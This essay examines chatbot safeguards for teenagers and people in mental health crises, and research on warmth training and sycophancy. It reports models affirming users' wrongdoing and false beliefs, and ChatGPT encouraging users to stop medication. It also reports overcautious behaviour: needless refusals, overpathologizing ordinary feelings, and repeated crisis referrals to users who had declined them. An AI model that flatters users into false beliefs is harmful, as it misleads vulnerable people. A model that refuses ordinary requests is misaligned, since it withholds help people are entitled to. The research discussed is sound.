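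Memory is the hardest setting to judge. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that a chatbot is less likely to form a relationship with a user if it remembers less about them. But Claude's lapses in new chats happened because it remembered too little. A developer can avoid this trade-off by storing warning signs separately from the details that make a chatbot feel like a friend. OpenAI's temporary safety notes are a step toward this.

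The mode also treats everyone from 13 to 17 alike. The institute ran the same prompts on accounts for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. A single standard will be too strict for many older teenagers or too loose for many younger ones.

### Rules against claiming feelings

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced a section for under-18s, which puts their safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". It calls for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the rules on relationships. With a user under 18, ChatGPT should not:

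- use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence
- suggest that it has personal feelings for the user
- claim to be conscious, or imply that it has a body
- take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if nothing in it is graphic.

Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked at which cues from a model might encourage a teenager to form a relationship with it, according to Eastern Eye's *Would you let your teenager talk to ChatGPT alone?*. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed include claims of consciousness, which give some support for removing such cues.

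The institute tested the rules by running 168 prompts about friendship, identity and similar subjects before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods. Its friendlier behaviour hardly changed. It named a favourite colour and told a tester that curiosity was its "closest equivalent to a hobby". When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", in the same words as before the launch. The romance filter also missed less obvious cues, such as the question "Are you cheating on me?", which ChatGPT answered as a partner.

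In the results, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. This should be fairly easy to correct.

The institute's standard may be too strict in places. It objects to phrases like "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply that the chatbot has mental states. But people ordinarily use these phrases when they hear bad news, and a reply to a suicidal teenager could easily sound cold without them. Supporters of these limits accept that chatbots will be somewhat less warm and less enjoyable to use, which is also a commercial cost for a company that benefits when people stay longer.

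Teenagers lose some harmless uses too. The ban on violent role-play also applies to a drama student rehearsing a scene. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI has since restricted teenagers' access to practical information about weapons, even when the question "appears harmless".

### Break reminders, quiet hours and small frictions

A break reminder is a message during a long session that suggests stopping for a while. OpenAI also shows them to adults but promised teenagers more frequent ones, according to Aryan in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens with added safety, parental controls*. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute's testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT seems to base reminders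 on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new ones could go all evening without a reminder.

A reminder only briefly irritates most users, but it could do more damage if it appeared just after someone had admitted to wanting to die, because they might read it as a request to go away. Developers should suppress reminders and any other pop-ups in those conversations. The institute's testers saw ChatGPT interrupt a conversation about hearing voices to ask which of two replies they preferred.

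Quiet Hours are stricter. During the times a parent has set, the app shuts down and displays the reason in a message. The teenager cannot dismiss the message, although changing the device's time zone gets around the restriction. This suits a family whose child chats until three in the morning. But a teenager in distress at that hour loses the chatbot when everyone else in the house is asleep. A developer could partly make up for this by keeping a helpline button on the locked screen.

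Smaller frictions leave the choice with the user. ChatGPT warns teenagers before they upload some images, in case the picture is private, and suggests Study Mode when they seem to want an assignment done for them. Users can ignore such prompts, so showing them to everyone is only a minor inconvenience, but they stop only people who were already somewhat inclined to stop. Whether reminders and frictions help users much is a separate question.

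None of this satisfied the institute. Its psychiatrists had marked 201 of its mental health prompts as needing a crisis resource. On accounts for 13-year-olds, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of cases in which it named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share in which it encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians judged much of the advice sound. The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model may account for some of the difference.

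The institute wants at least 95%, and it asked OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. This is a much larger restriction than the 2025 advice, because teenagers would lose help with schoolwork as well as emotional support.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI has already tried something similar. Its users talk to invented characters, often for company, so it could not separate emotional use from the rest of the product as easily as a homework tool might. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer, a teenager, sued the company over his death. The same day, Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also tried parental controls and stricter content filters.

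A year later, Character.AI gave up on making the chats safe enough for minors. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 29 October that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and be limited to two hours a day until then. The company combined its own age checks with those of outside firms. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports both praise from child safety advocates and questions about the age checks.

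On the day the chats ended, Character.AI launched a replacement called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* explains that a teenager picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and then makes choices as the plot branches. This keeps some of the fiction but removes the open-ended chat in which a user can confide in a character every night.

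Many teenagers took Character.AI's ban badly. Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German article that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots and that it wasn't fair. A 16-year-old in Ontario had been spending five to eight hours a day with them. These reactions show how strong the attachments had become, which supports the ban, but also that a sudden end could hurt someone with few other friends. Character.AI warned users in advance, let them download their chats and allowed the heaviest users an hour a day for a while longer.

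Other teenagers lost access to chatbots that had done them no obvious harm. In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, researchers describe their analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official Discord community. Fifty-nine per cent of these users had made their own characters. One had written a three-book saga through conversations with them, and others used "comfort bots" based on favourite book characters to cheer themselves up. The study shows that the ban ended a good deal of creative play, but it can't show how common harm was, because people who join a fan community and post in it are likely to be the happier users.

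How many teenagers a wider ban would affect depends on what it covers. Common Sense Media reports that three in four use AI for companionship, while a Pew survey found that only 12% had used it for emotional support or advice. The surveys probably asked about different things, since a teenager can enjoy talking to a character without seeking help from it.

Some of the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI may have moved to other services. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered AI companions with weak safeguards and did a poor job of identifying users under 18. The number of teenagers who moved to a service like that is unknown. If most did, the ban protected Character.AI more than it protected them, which is an argument for applying the same rule to every company.

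KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which raised the question of what would happen to millions of private conversations. The ban may have hurt the company's business, but it was also facing lawsuits over harm to minors, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that restrictions ruin a product.

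The ban did not help adults with the same problem. Dr. Web also describes José Ignacio Trujillo, a 34-year-old user who welcomed it. He had long since stopped enjoying his hours of chatting but could not quit. A daily limit that adults could set for themselves, but not lift until the next day, would give people like him some help without restricting anyone else.

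## The case for intervening less

Some critics think that safeguards can hurt vulnerable people, and that developers who fear lawsuits will add too many. Most accept that chatbots have done serious harm. But they worry about the far larger number of anxious, grieving or lonely users whom chatbots seem to help, and who may now get a refusal or a helpline number instead.

### Miers and Yeh on liability

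Miers and Yeh made this argument in April 2026 in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Yeh is a student. They begin with people who don't get formal care. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Many are ashamed, and some, such as pilots, could lose their certification for getting treatment. Others fear that calling 988 will bring the police, or feel that a crisis line is too much for a passing thought. A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't judge people and generally doesn't report them, so they tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

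Miers and Yeh then argue that if families could sue a company over any conversation later linked to a suicide, the company would try to protect itself, because it can't prevent every suicide. It might give out the 988 number at the first mention of distress, or end the conversation, and either could deepen a user's shame and hopelessness. It would also invest less in recognising suicidal users, because every attempt to help one could lead to a lawsuit. They say something similar happened on social media, where companies under pressure hid or banned discussion of suicide and people took it to places with less oversight.

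The claim about secrecy has some support. In a national survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 63.3% of those who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, according to *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* from Becker's Behavioral Health. But people who don't know that a teenager confides in a chatbot are unlikely to notice when the chatbot makes things worse.

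The prediction about companies is weaker. California's law lets people sue over injuries from a violation, so a company that follows the rules isn't liable under that law just because a user later died. Companies can still be sued for negligence, and defending against even a weak claim can cost a small company enough to make it settle. But the largest developers haven't withdrawn. In May, Miers acknowledged in Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that new legislation had not stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models.

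In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September, eight months after California's law took effect. Their simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral. Fourteen of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal, which suggests that chatbots are not generally withdrawing from these conversations. The researchers ran the tests without a system prompt, so the consumer apps may be more cautious.

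### What 30 Replika users can show

Miers and Yeh's most striking evidence comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) report that 30 of the students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

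Thirty people saying this unprompted is good evidence that some users believe a chatbot kept them alive, and they may well be right. Their accounts can't show how many would otherwise have died, since many people who think about suicide never attempt it. They also can't show whether Replika prevented more harm than it caused. The researchers recruited by email from a list of Replika's users and accepted only students who had used the app for more than a month, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad first week and anyone who had died. The accounts of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed have the opposite bias, so nobody can calculate the net effect by comparing the 30 lives reportedly saved with the four reported deaths.

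Miers and Yeh also make the results sound a little better than they are. They write that most users described Replika as a friend or confidant, but the researchers coded that kind of use in 501 of the 1,006 users, just under half. About 37% reported no benefit.

Replika also had safeguards in 2021. Psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and the app immediately referred users who typed keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse to crisis lines and similar services. Nobody knows whether those referrals helped the 30 users, but their accounts suggest that people can keep trusting a chatbot that refers them elsewhere. This weakens the case against referrals in general, though not against clumsy ones.

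The other study Miers and Yeh rely on is a survey in which more than 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, 2025) shows that this figure is based on 112 people, of whom 73 found the advice "somewhat" helpful, 31 "very" helpful and 8 not helpful. The survey defined such advice as help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", so it provides very little evidence about suicide. Users' ratings are also a poor check on sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update showed.

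*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, suggests that chatbots may help mainly by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. It contrasts the Replika result with a study in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Miers and Yeh's evidence is therefore more persuasive for lonely or anxious users than for people in immediate danger. They would partly agree, since they say traditional care and crisis lines are essential for some people in acute crisis.

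### Adult autonomy and the safety router

Another argument for restraint is based on personal freedom, so it applies whether or not chatbots help people. Adults don't need anyone's approval to read bleak novels, drink alone or tell a friend that life is pointless. On this view, they should be equally free to choose which chatbot they use and what they discuss with it, even if they sometimes choose badly.

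OpenAI accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the three principles in the title conflict. He argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of legal protection as talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for the most serious risks. He also quoted a company phrase, "Treat our adult users like adults", under which the model should help an adult, but not a teenager, write a story that depicts a suicide. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Altman admitted that asking some adults for identity documents compromises their privacy, but called this a worthwhile tradeoff for protecting teenagers.

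Twelve days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a system that could override an adult's choice of model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a different model for that message, and that it would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented this routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

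Some paying users were furious. One subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, of paying for GPT-4o but being unable to keep a conversation on it, and asked whether OpenAI would add an opt-out. When OpenAI later invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, it received more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder reports that users described complaints about work and fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons triggering the router. Some neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts said the changes had made it harder to use. The Decoder also notes that people who post in that forum are far more engaged than most ChatGPT users, who never explore the different models.

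Secretly switching users to another model is hard to defend. Labeling the reply is easy, and someone who discovers an unannounced switch may reasonably wonder what else the company is doing. By the time of the Reddit session, users were seeing at least some replies marked as coming from another model. The objection to switching itself is less clear. Many of the complaints came from people who wanted GPT-4o back. They called it empathetic and may have been grieving for it, but OpenAI had once made that same model excessively sycophantic. Their preference deserves weight, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them.

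### Ordinary feelings treated as symptoms

Safeguards can also make a chatbot worse for people who were never at risk. Lee and colleagues call it "overpathologizing" when a chatbot unnecessarily interprets normal emotions in clinical terms. In their milder examples, the chatbot suggests that an everyday experience might be a feature of a personality disorder. In the most severe, it recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on very little evidence.

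In a less clinical example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a user asks ChatGPT why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't suggested that they were broken. OpenAI conceded that this model could sound overbearing, make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions and refuse questions it could safely answer. When asked for trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, the model began with a long explanation of why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. Users had complained on Reddit that ChatGPT made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*.

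Unnecessary reassurance proved hard to remove. OpenAI presents the new model's answer about San Francisco as free of it, but the answer's first sentence still includes the words "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them".

Interviews give a better sense of how refusals feel to users. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user had said that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. The model unexpectedly told another user, who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, that it couldn't break curses. A third said that the first refusal had made her feel ashamed. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) plausibly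 argues that an abrupt refusal can leave a severely distressed user isolated and so raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, though one said that giving out only a crisis number could feel as if the AI was "hanging up on them". They rated refusals more favourably than users did, with an average of 4.07 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Both averages are close to the middle, and most of the scenarios came from online complaints, so typical refusals may be better than these.

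Intervening can also make fiction worse. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum user complained that the model had lost its realism in scenes of emotional and moral tension. Another user suspected that the router was the cause, but neither could check.

Crisis messages can also get in the way of treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress, a therapist guides the patient back through the traumatic memory. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models interrupted the exercise with grounding techniques, false reassurance or crisis resources. Other language models scored all four at 0.91 or higher for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases they scored three of the four at only 0.22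 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. These results matter most to companies that build therapy products, because a general chatbot may be right to interrupt someone who is reliving an assault alone at home.

Repeated referrals are easier to document. In 99.3% of conversations, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested, was still recommending outside help after the user had refused it ten times. During that phase, only 2% of its replies included a question about whether the user was safe. A person who had explained ten times that they didn't want to call anyone would mainly learn that the chatbot wasn't listening.

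The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader criticism in October 2025, after OpenAI added rules on delusions, mania and emotional reliance to its Model Spec. He called the changes progress and thought blunt rules might be necessary given how OpenAI's models behaved. But he worried that OpenAI was concentrating on avoiding blame and following defensive "best practices" rather than on helping people. He pointed out that a high compliance score doesn't show that the required behaviour is right. He was harsher about Anthropic, which had told Claude to watch for signs of dependency that included harmless remarks such as "talking to you helps". He thought a classifier should look for the rare unhealthy attachment so that Claude could behave normally with everyone else.

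Needless refusals are rare in some tests, such as Anthropic's on suicide and self-harm. But those tests count only refusals, so they miss condescending answers. Developers who want to detect overcorrection also need to measure tone, as OpenAI did when it checked GPT-6 Astra for judgmental caveats.

### What developers would do instead

People who favour restraint would make more safeguards optional. Trusted Contact fits their view because it is opt-in. Miers called the idea "interesting" but doubted that it would protect OpenAI from liability if a user still came to harm.

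People who favor intervening less would rather inform users than compel them. One professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted something like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot might be starting to do harm. A user wanted a short explanation of the chatbot's limits before any deep conversation, so that a later refusal wouldn't feel like a betrayal. Developers could also tell users what their staff may read and when they may call the police.

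A chatbot that intervened less would ask what someone meant before treating a dark remark as an emergency, and would save urgent referrals for people who seem to be in real danger. Even then it could offer a choice, for example between calling a crisis line and texting one. This would spare many people an unwanted helpline message, but it would miss some who only hint at what they intend.

The same concern for privacy is a reason to keep sensitive conversations for only a short time. Nobody can leak, subpoena or sell a deleted record, and the risk of this happening to stored records became more concrete when Character.AI went bankrupt. But a developer that deletes everything can't notice someone getting worse over several weeks. OpenAI's short-lived safety notes are a reasonable compromise if they do expire.

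The most contested proposal is legal protection for developers who try to help. Miers and Yeh suggest something like Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* explains that before Section 230, a court ruling had made a company that moderated its forums more liable than one that didn't, so the safest course was not to moderate. A similar shield for chatbots would let developers get better at detecting users at risk and referring them to help without giving anyone new grounds to sue.

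But Section 230 protects careless websites along with careful ones. Protection that broad could have covered OpenAI when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Protection for good-faith care would need conditions, such as testing before launch and responding promptly to known failures, and courts would then have to decide whether a company had met them. Others think the existing laws are a good start. *Mitigating Suicide Risk for Minors Involving AI Chatbots* (Cohen and De Freitas, 2025) credits California's law with making companion chatbots safer and recommends further steps.

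Miers and Yeh see promise in a system where AI flags risk in real time and trained people step in. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about secrecy, since they also say that people confide in chatbots because no human is on the other side. The two views are compatible only if users know about the system beforehand and can refuse it.

### People who cannot protect themselves in a crisis

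Optional safeguards depend on the judgment of the person they protect, which a crisis can take away. Miers concedes part of this in Techdirt, citing the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which says that people in a suicidal crisis think less flexibly and lose access to their normal ways of coping. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no reason to leave a safeguard on. If OpenAI let users switch off the router, the people it was built for would probably be among the first to do so.

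Users also need information early enough to act on it. John Jacquez, a 34-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who is suing OpenAI, told Futurism that he "never would've touched" ChatGPT if he had known it could reinforce delusions. His account supports clear warnings. But Futurism also reviewed cases in which ChatGPT encouraged users with a mental illness to stop taking their medication, and a warning that someone read while well may do little to counter that encouragement.

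Some people resent an intervention at first but later approve of it. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but who later said that it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, but another user avoided 988 because she feared a visit from the police.

Intervening less also has risks. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When a user declined a referral and said they would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety in the same reply, but a lonely person could easily take the promise as a reason not to call anyone else.

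None of this justifies giving a user the same phone number ten times. After a refusal, chatbots urged the simulated user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those replies. A chatbot that asked might learn that the obstacle was money, shame or fear of the police, and could then suggest something the person would accept.

Developers can also let people make binding choices while they are well. Someone with bipolar disorder could turn on stricter safeguards and require a week's delay before turning them off. This respects autonomy better than a rule imposed on everyone, but it only helps people who know they are at risk. Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness and no reason to prepare for a crisis, so only safeguards that were on by default could have protected him.

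## Can a model be more candid without becoming cold?

Training against sycophancy would have covered Allan Brooks's conversations, but if the more candid model is colder, less popular or less useful, that affects everyone. It is unclear, for example, whether users found Anthropic's new model colder after its training on relationship advice.

It helps to separate the tone of a reply from what the reply agrees to. Suppose the man who sees instructions in number plates asks whether they are really there. Either tone can go with either answer:

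| | Agrees with him | Disagrees with him |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "How frightening, and how sharp of you to notice. I see it too." | "That sounds frightening, and I'm glad you told me. I don't think the plates carry messages." |
| Neutral | "The sequence you describe is consistent with deliberate coding." | "The authorities issue plates by a fixed system. They contain no messages." |

Most developers would want the warm reply that disagrees. The neutral reply that agrees is easy to overlook because it isn't effusive, but it could harm him more than open flattery, since it sounds like an expert's opinion. Real models write replies like this. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to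 understand the relationship.

A reply can be both warm and candid. The dispute is over whether training can reliably produce such replies and whether users will accept them.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four smaller open models on the rewrites.

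Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong on tests of trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst conditions.) The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

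The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and says the user is right. Warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the users were also emotional.

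To test whether fine-tuning in any style would cause the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept most of their general ability. Only the smallest did worse on a test of broad knowledge, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm replies were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after adjusting for length.

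This is good evidence that one common way of making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. It is weaker evidence about warmth in general, because the researchers' definition of a warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and an informal register. Training a model to validate people in every reply partly trains it to agree with them. The rewrites were also supposed to keep the content the same, but the researchers checked a random sample of only 50 messages.

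Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested all date from 2024 and that developers may train current ones more carefully. Their published paper makes a slightly weaker claim than their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They don't claim that every way of adding warmth makes a model less reliable. They suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but did not try it.

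### A control with no change of tone

The cold control showed that training on cold rewrites did little harm, but not what training on the original replies would do. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites.

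Training on the original replies produced average scores no better than training on the warm ones. On four tests similar to those that Ibrahim and colleagues used, Llama's average score fell by about 7 points with either version. DeepSeek's fell by 13 points with the original replies and 7 with the warm ones. Qwen's rose by about 4 points in both cases because of a large gain on one test of honesty. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. The original replies also came from an early ChatGPT, so newer models trained on them may have learned its mistakes.

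This doesn't overturn the earlier experiment. The cold control used the three largest models, while Shi and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and about ten times as many conversations. Small models may forget more in any fine-tuning. If so, warmth could still be causing the harm in the larger ones.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports both sides. They assembled 4,803 prompts closer to the tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm in examples designed to counter sycophancy. The uniformly warm version did worse than the mixed one in all three models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

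| Model | Honesty before training | After uniformly warm training | After mixed-tone training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

That is hard to square with the paper's title, though the two sets of answers may have differed in content as well as tone.

The mixed version also made all three models slightly less sycophantic. Llama resisted the user's opinion in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, and its score for answering counselling questions rose from 3.47 to 3.57. DeepSeek improved a little on both measures, while Qwen became less sycophantic but worse at counselling. So a model can become both more candid and more empathetic, at least by small amounts. But all three models still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time, so none was candid in the ordinary sense.

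Two smaller results suggest that developers should avoid indiscriminate warmth. An instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%, while an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts the researchers tried. In a single run, they also trained a small model with a reward centred on empathy. It became more empathetic but slightly more sycophantic, and its honesty and recall of facts got worse.

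When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, the models they tested became more honest and slightly less sycophantic, but their medical reasoning usually got worse. The original Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent distressed users to crisis services instead of answering. Such a referral would badly serve a frightened person with a real question about a drug interaction.

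### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's agreement affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, a large set of requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

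Three experiments with 2,405 American adults followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would blame them, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
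|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. Making amends meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

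The first experiment varied tone and agreement separately, so it bears most directly on coldness. Tone, whether friendly and human-like or flat and machine-like, made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a sycophantic model sound more clinical would therefore probably not protect anyone. The result also suggests that developers can keep a warm tone, since warmth did not noticeably weaken the effect of disagreement.

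Ibrahim and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. They found that training a model to sound warm can make it agree with users more, while Cheng and colleagues fixed in advance what each reply agreed to and varied its tone. A friendly tone can be harmless in a given reply even when training a model to use it is risky.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison in their experiments, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from approval making people stubborn, from disapproval making them contrite, or from both. In the real conflicts, the chatbot also had only the participant's account, and some of the participants it criticised may have deserved support. A model that has learned to recommend apologies could harm someone whose partner is abusive.

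### The exchange in *Science*

Meng (2026) responded to the study in a July letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that training on what users prefer predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the comparison with people. Strangers on Reddit have no relationship with the user to protect, whereas a friend who heard the same story might well take the user's side. If so, the models would look less unusual.

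Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, often all at once. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They leave open whether friends would have agreed more or less than the models. Friends probably flatter each other, but a friend will still be around when the advice goes wrong, and may know the other person in the dispute.

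According to Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic and harder to use, especially for vulnerable people. Cheng and colleagues respond by citing the experiment that varied tone. That experiment shows that a friendly style did not cause the effects on judgment, but it doesn't resolve Meng's concern because it doesn't show that people find a candid model just as kind.

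### When people prefer the answer that harms them

The participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than candid ones, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They often described the agreeing models as "objective" or "fair".

This creates a problem for a developer who relies on users' reactions. Suppose it tests a candid version and an agreeing version of its chatbot on a million people each, and the agreeing version gets more thumbs-up and return visits. If that version also leaves thousands of people less willing to apologise to a sister or a colleague, the results won't show it, because the harm happens outside the app. The developer then launches the agreeing version in good faith. A developer that knew about the harm and launched the candid version might lose users to a competitor. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt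 that the market will fix sycophancy and want regulators to consider audits of models' behaviour before launch.

The preference was real but not overwhelming, at about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats for both quality and willingness to return. Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice had worked.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar result in real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of what they call disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Disempowerment here means that users risk adopting false beliefs, borrowing moral judgments or acting in ways that don't fit their own values. In one pattern, Claude wrote entire romantic conversations for people, down to how many hours to wait before sending each message.

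Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and conversations with signs that a user had acted in this way got much lower ratings than average. But when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings stayed above average. The second result is more worrying for people with delusions because, unlike someone who regrets a text message, a user who now believes that the police are watching him thinks the chatbot has helped and has no bad experience to report.

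These ratings can't show that users liked the conversations because of the risky behaviour. People choose which conversations to rate, a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

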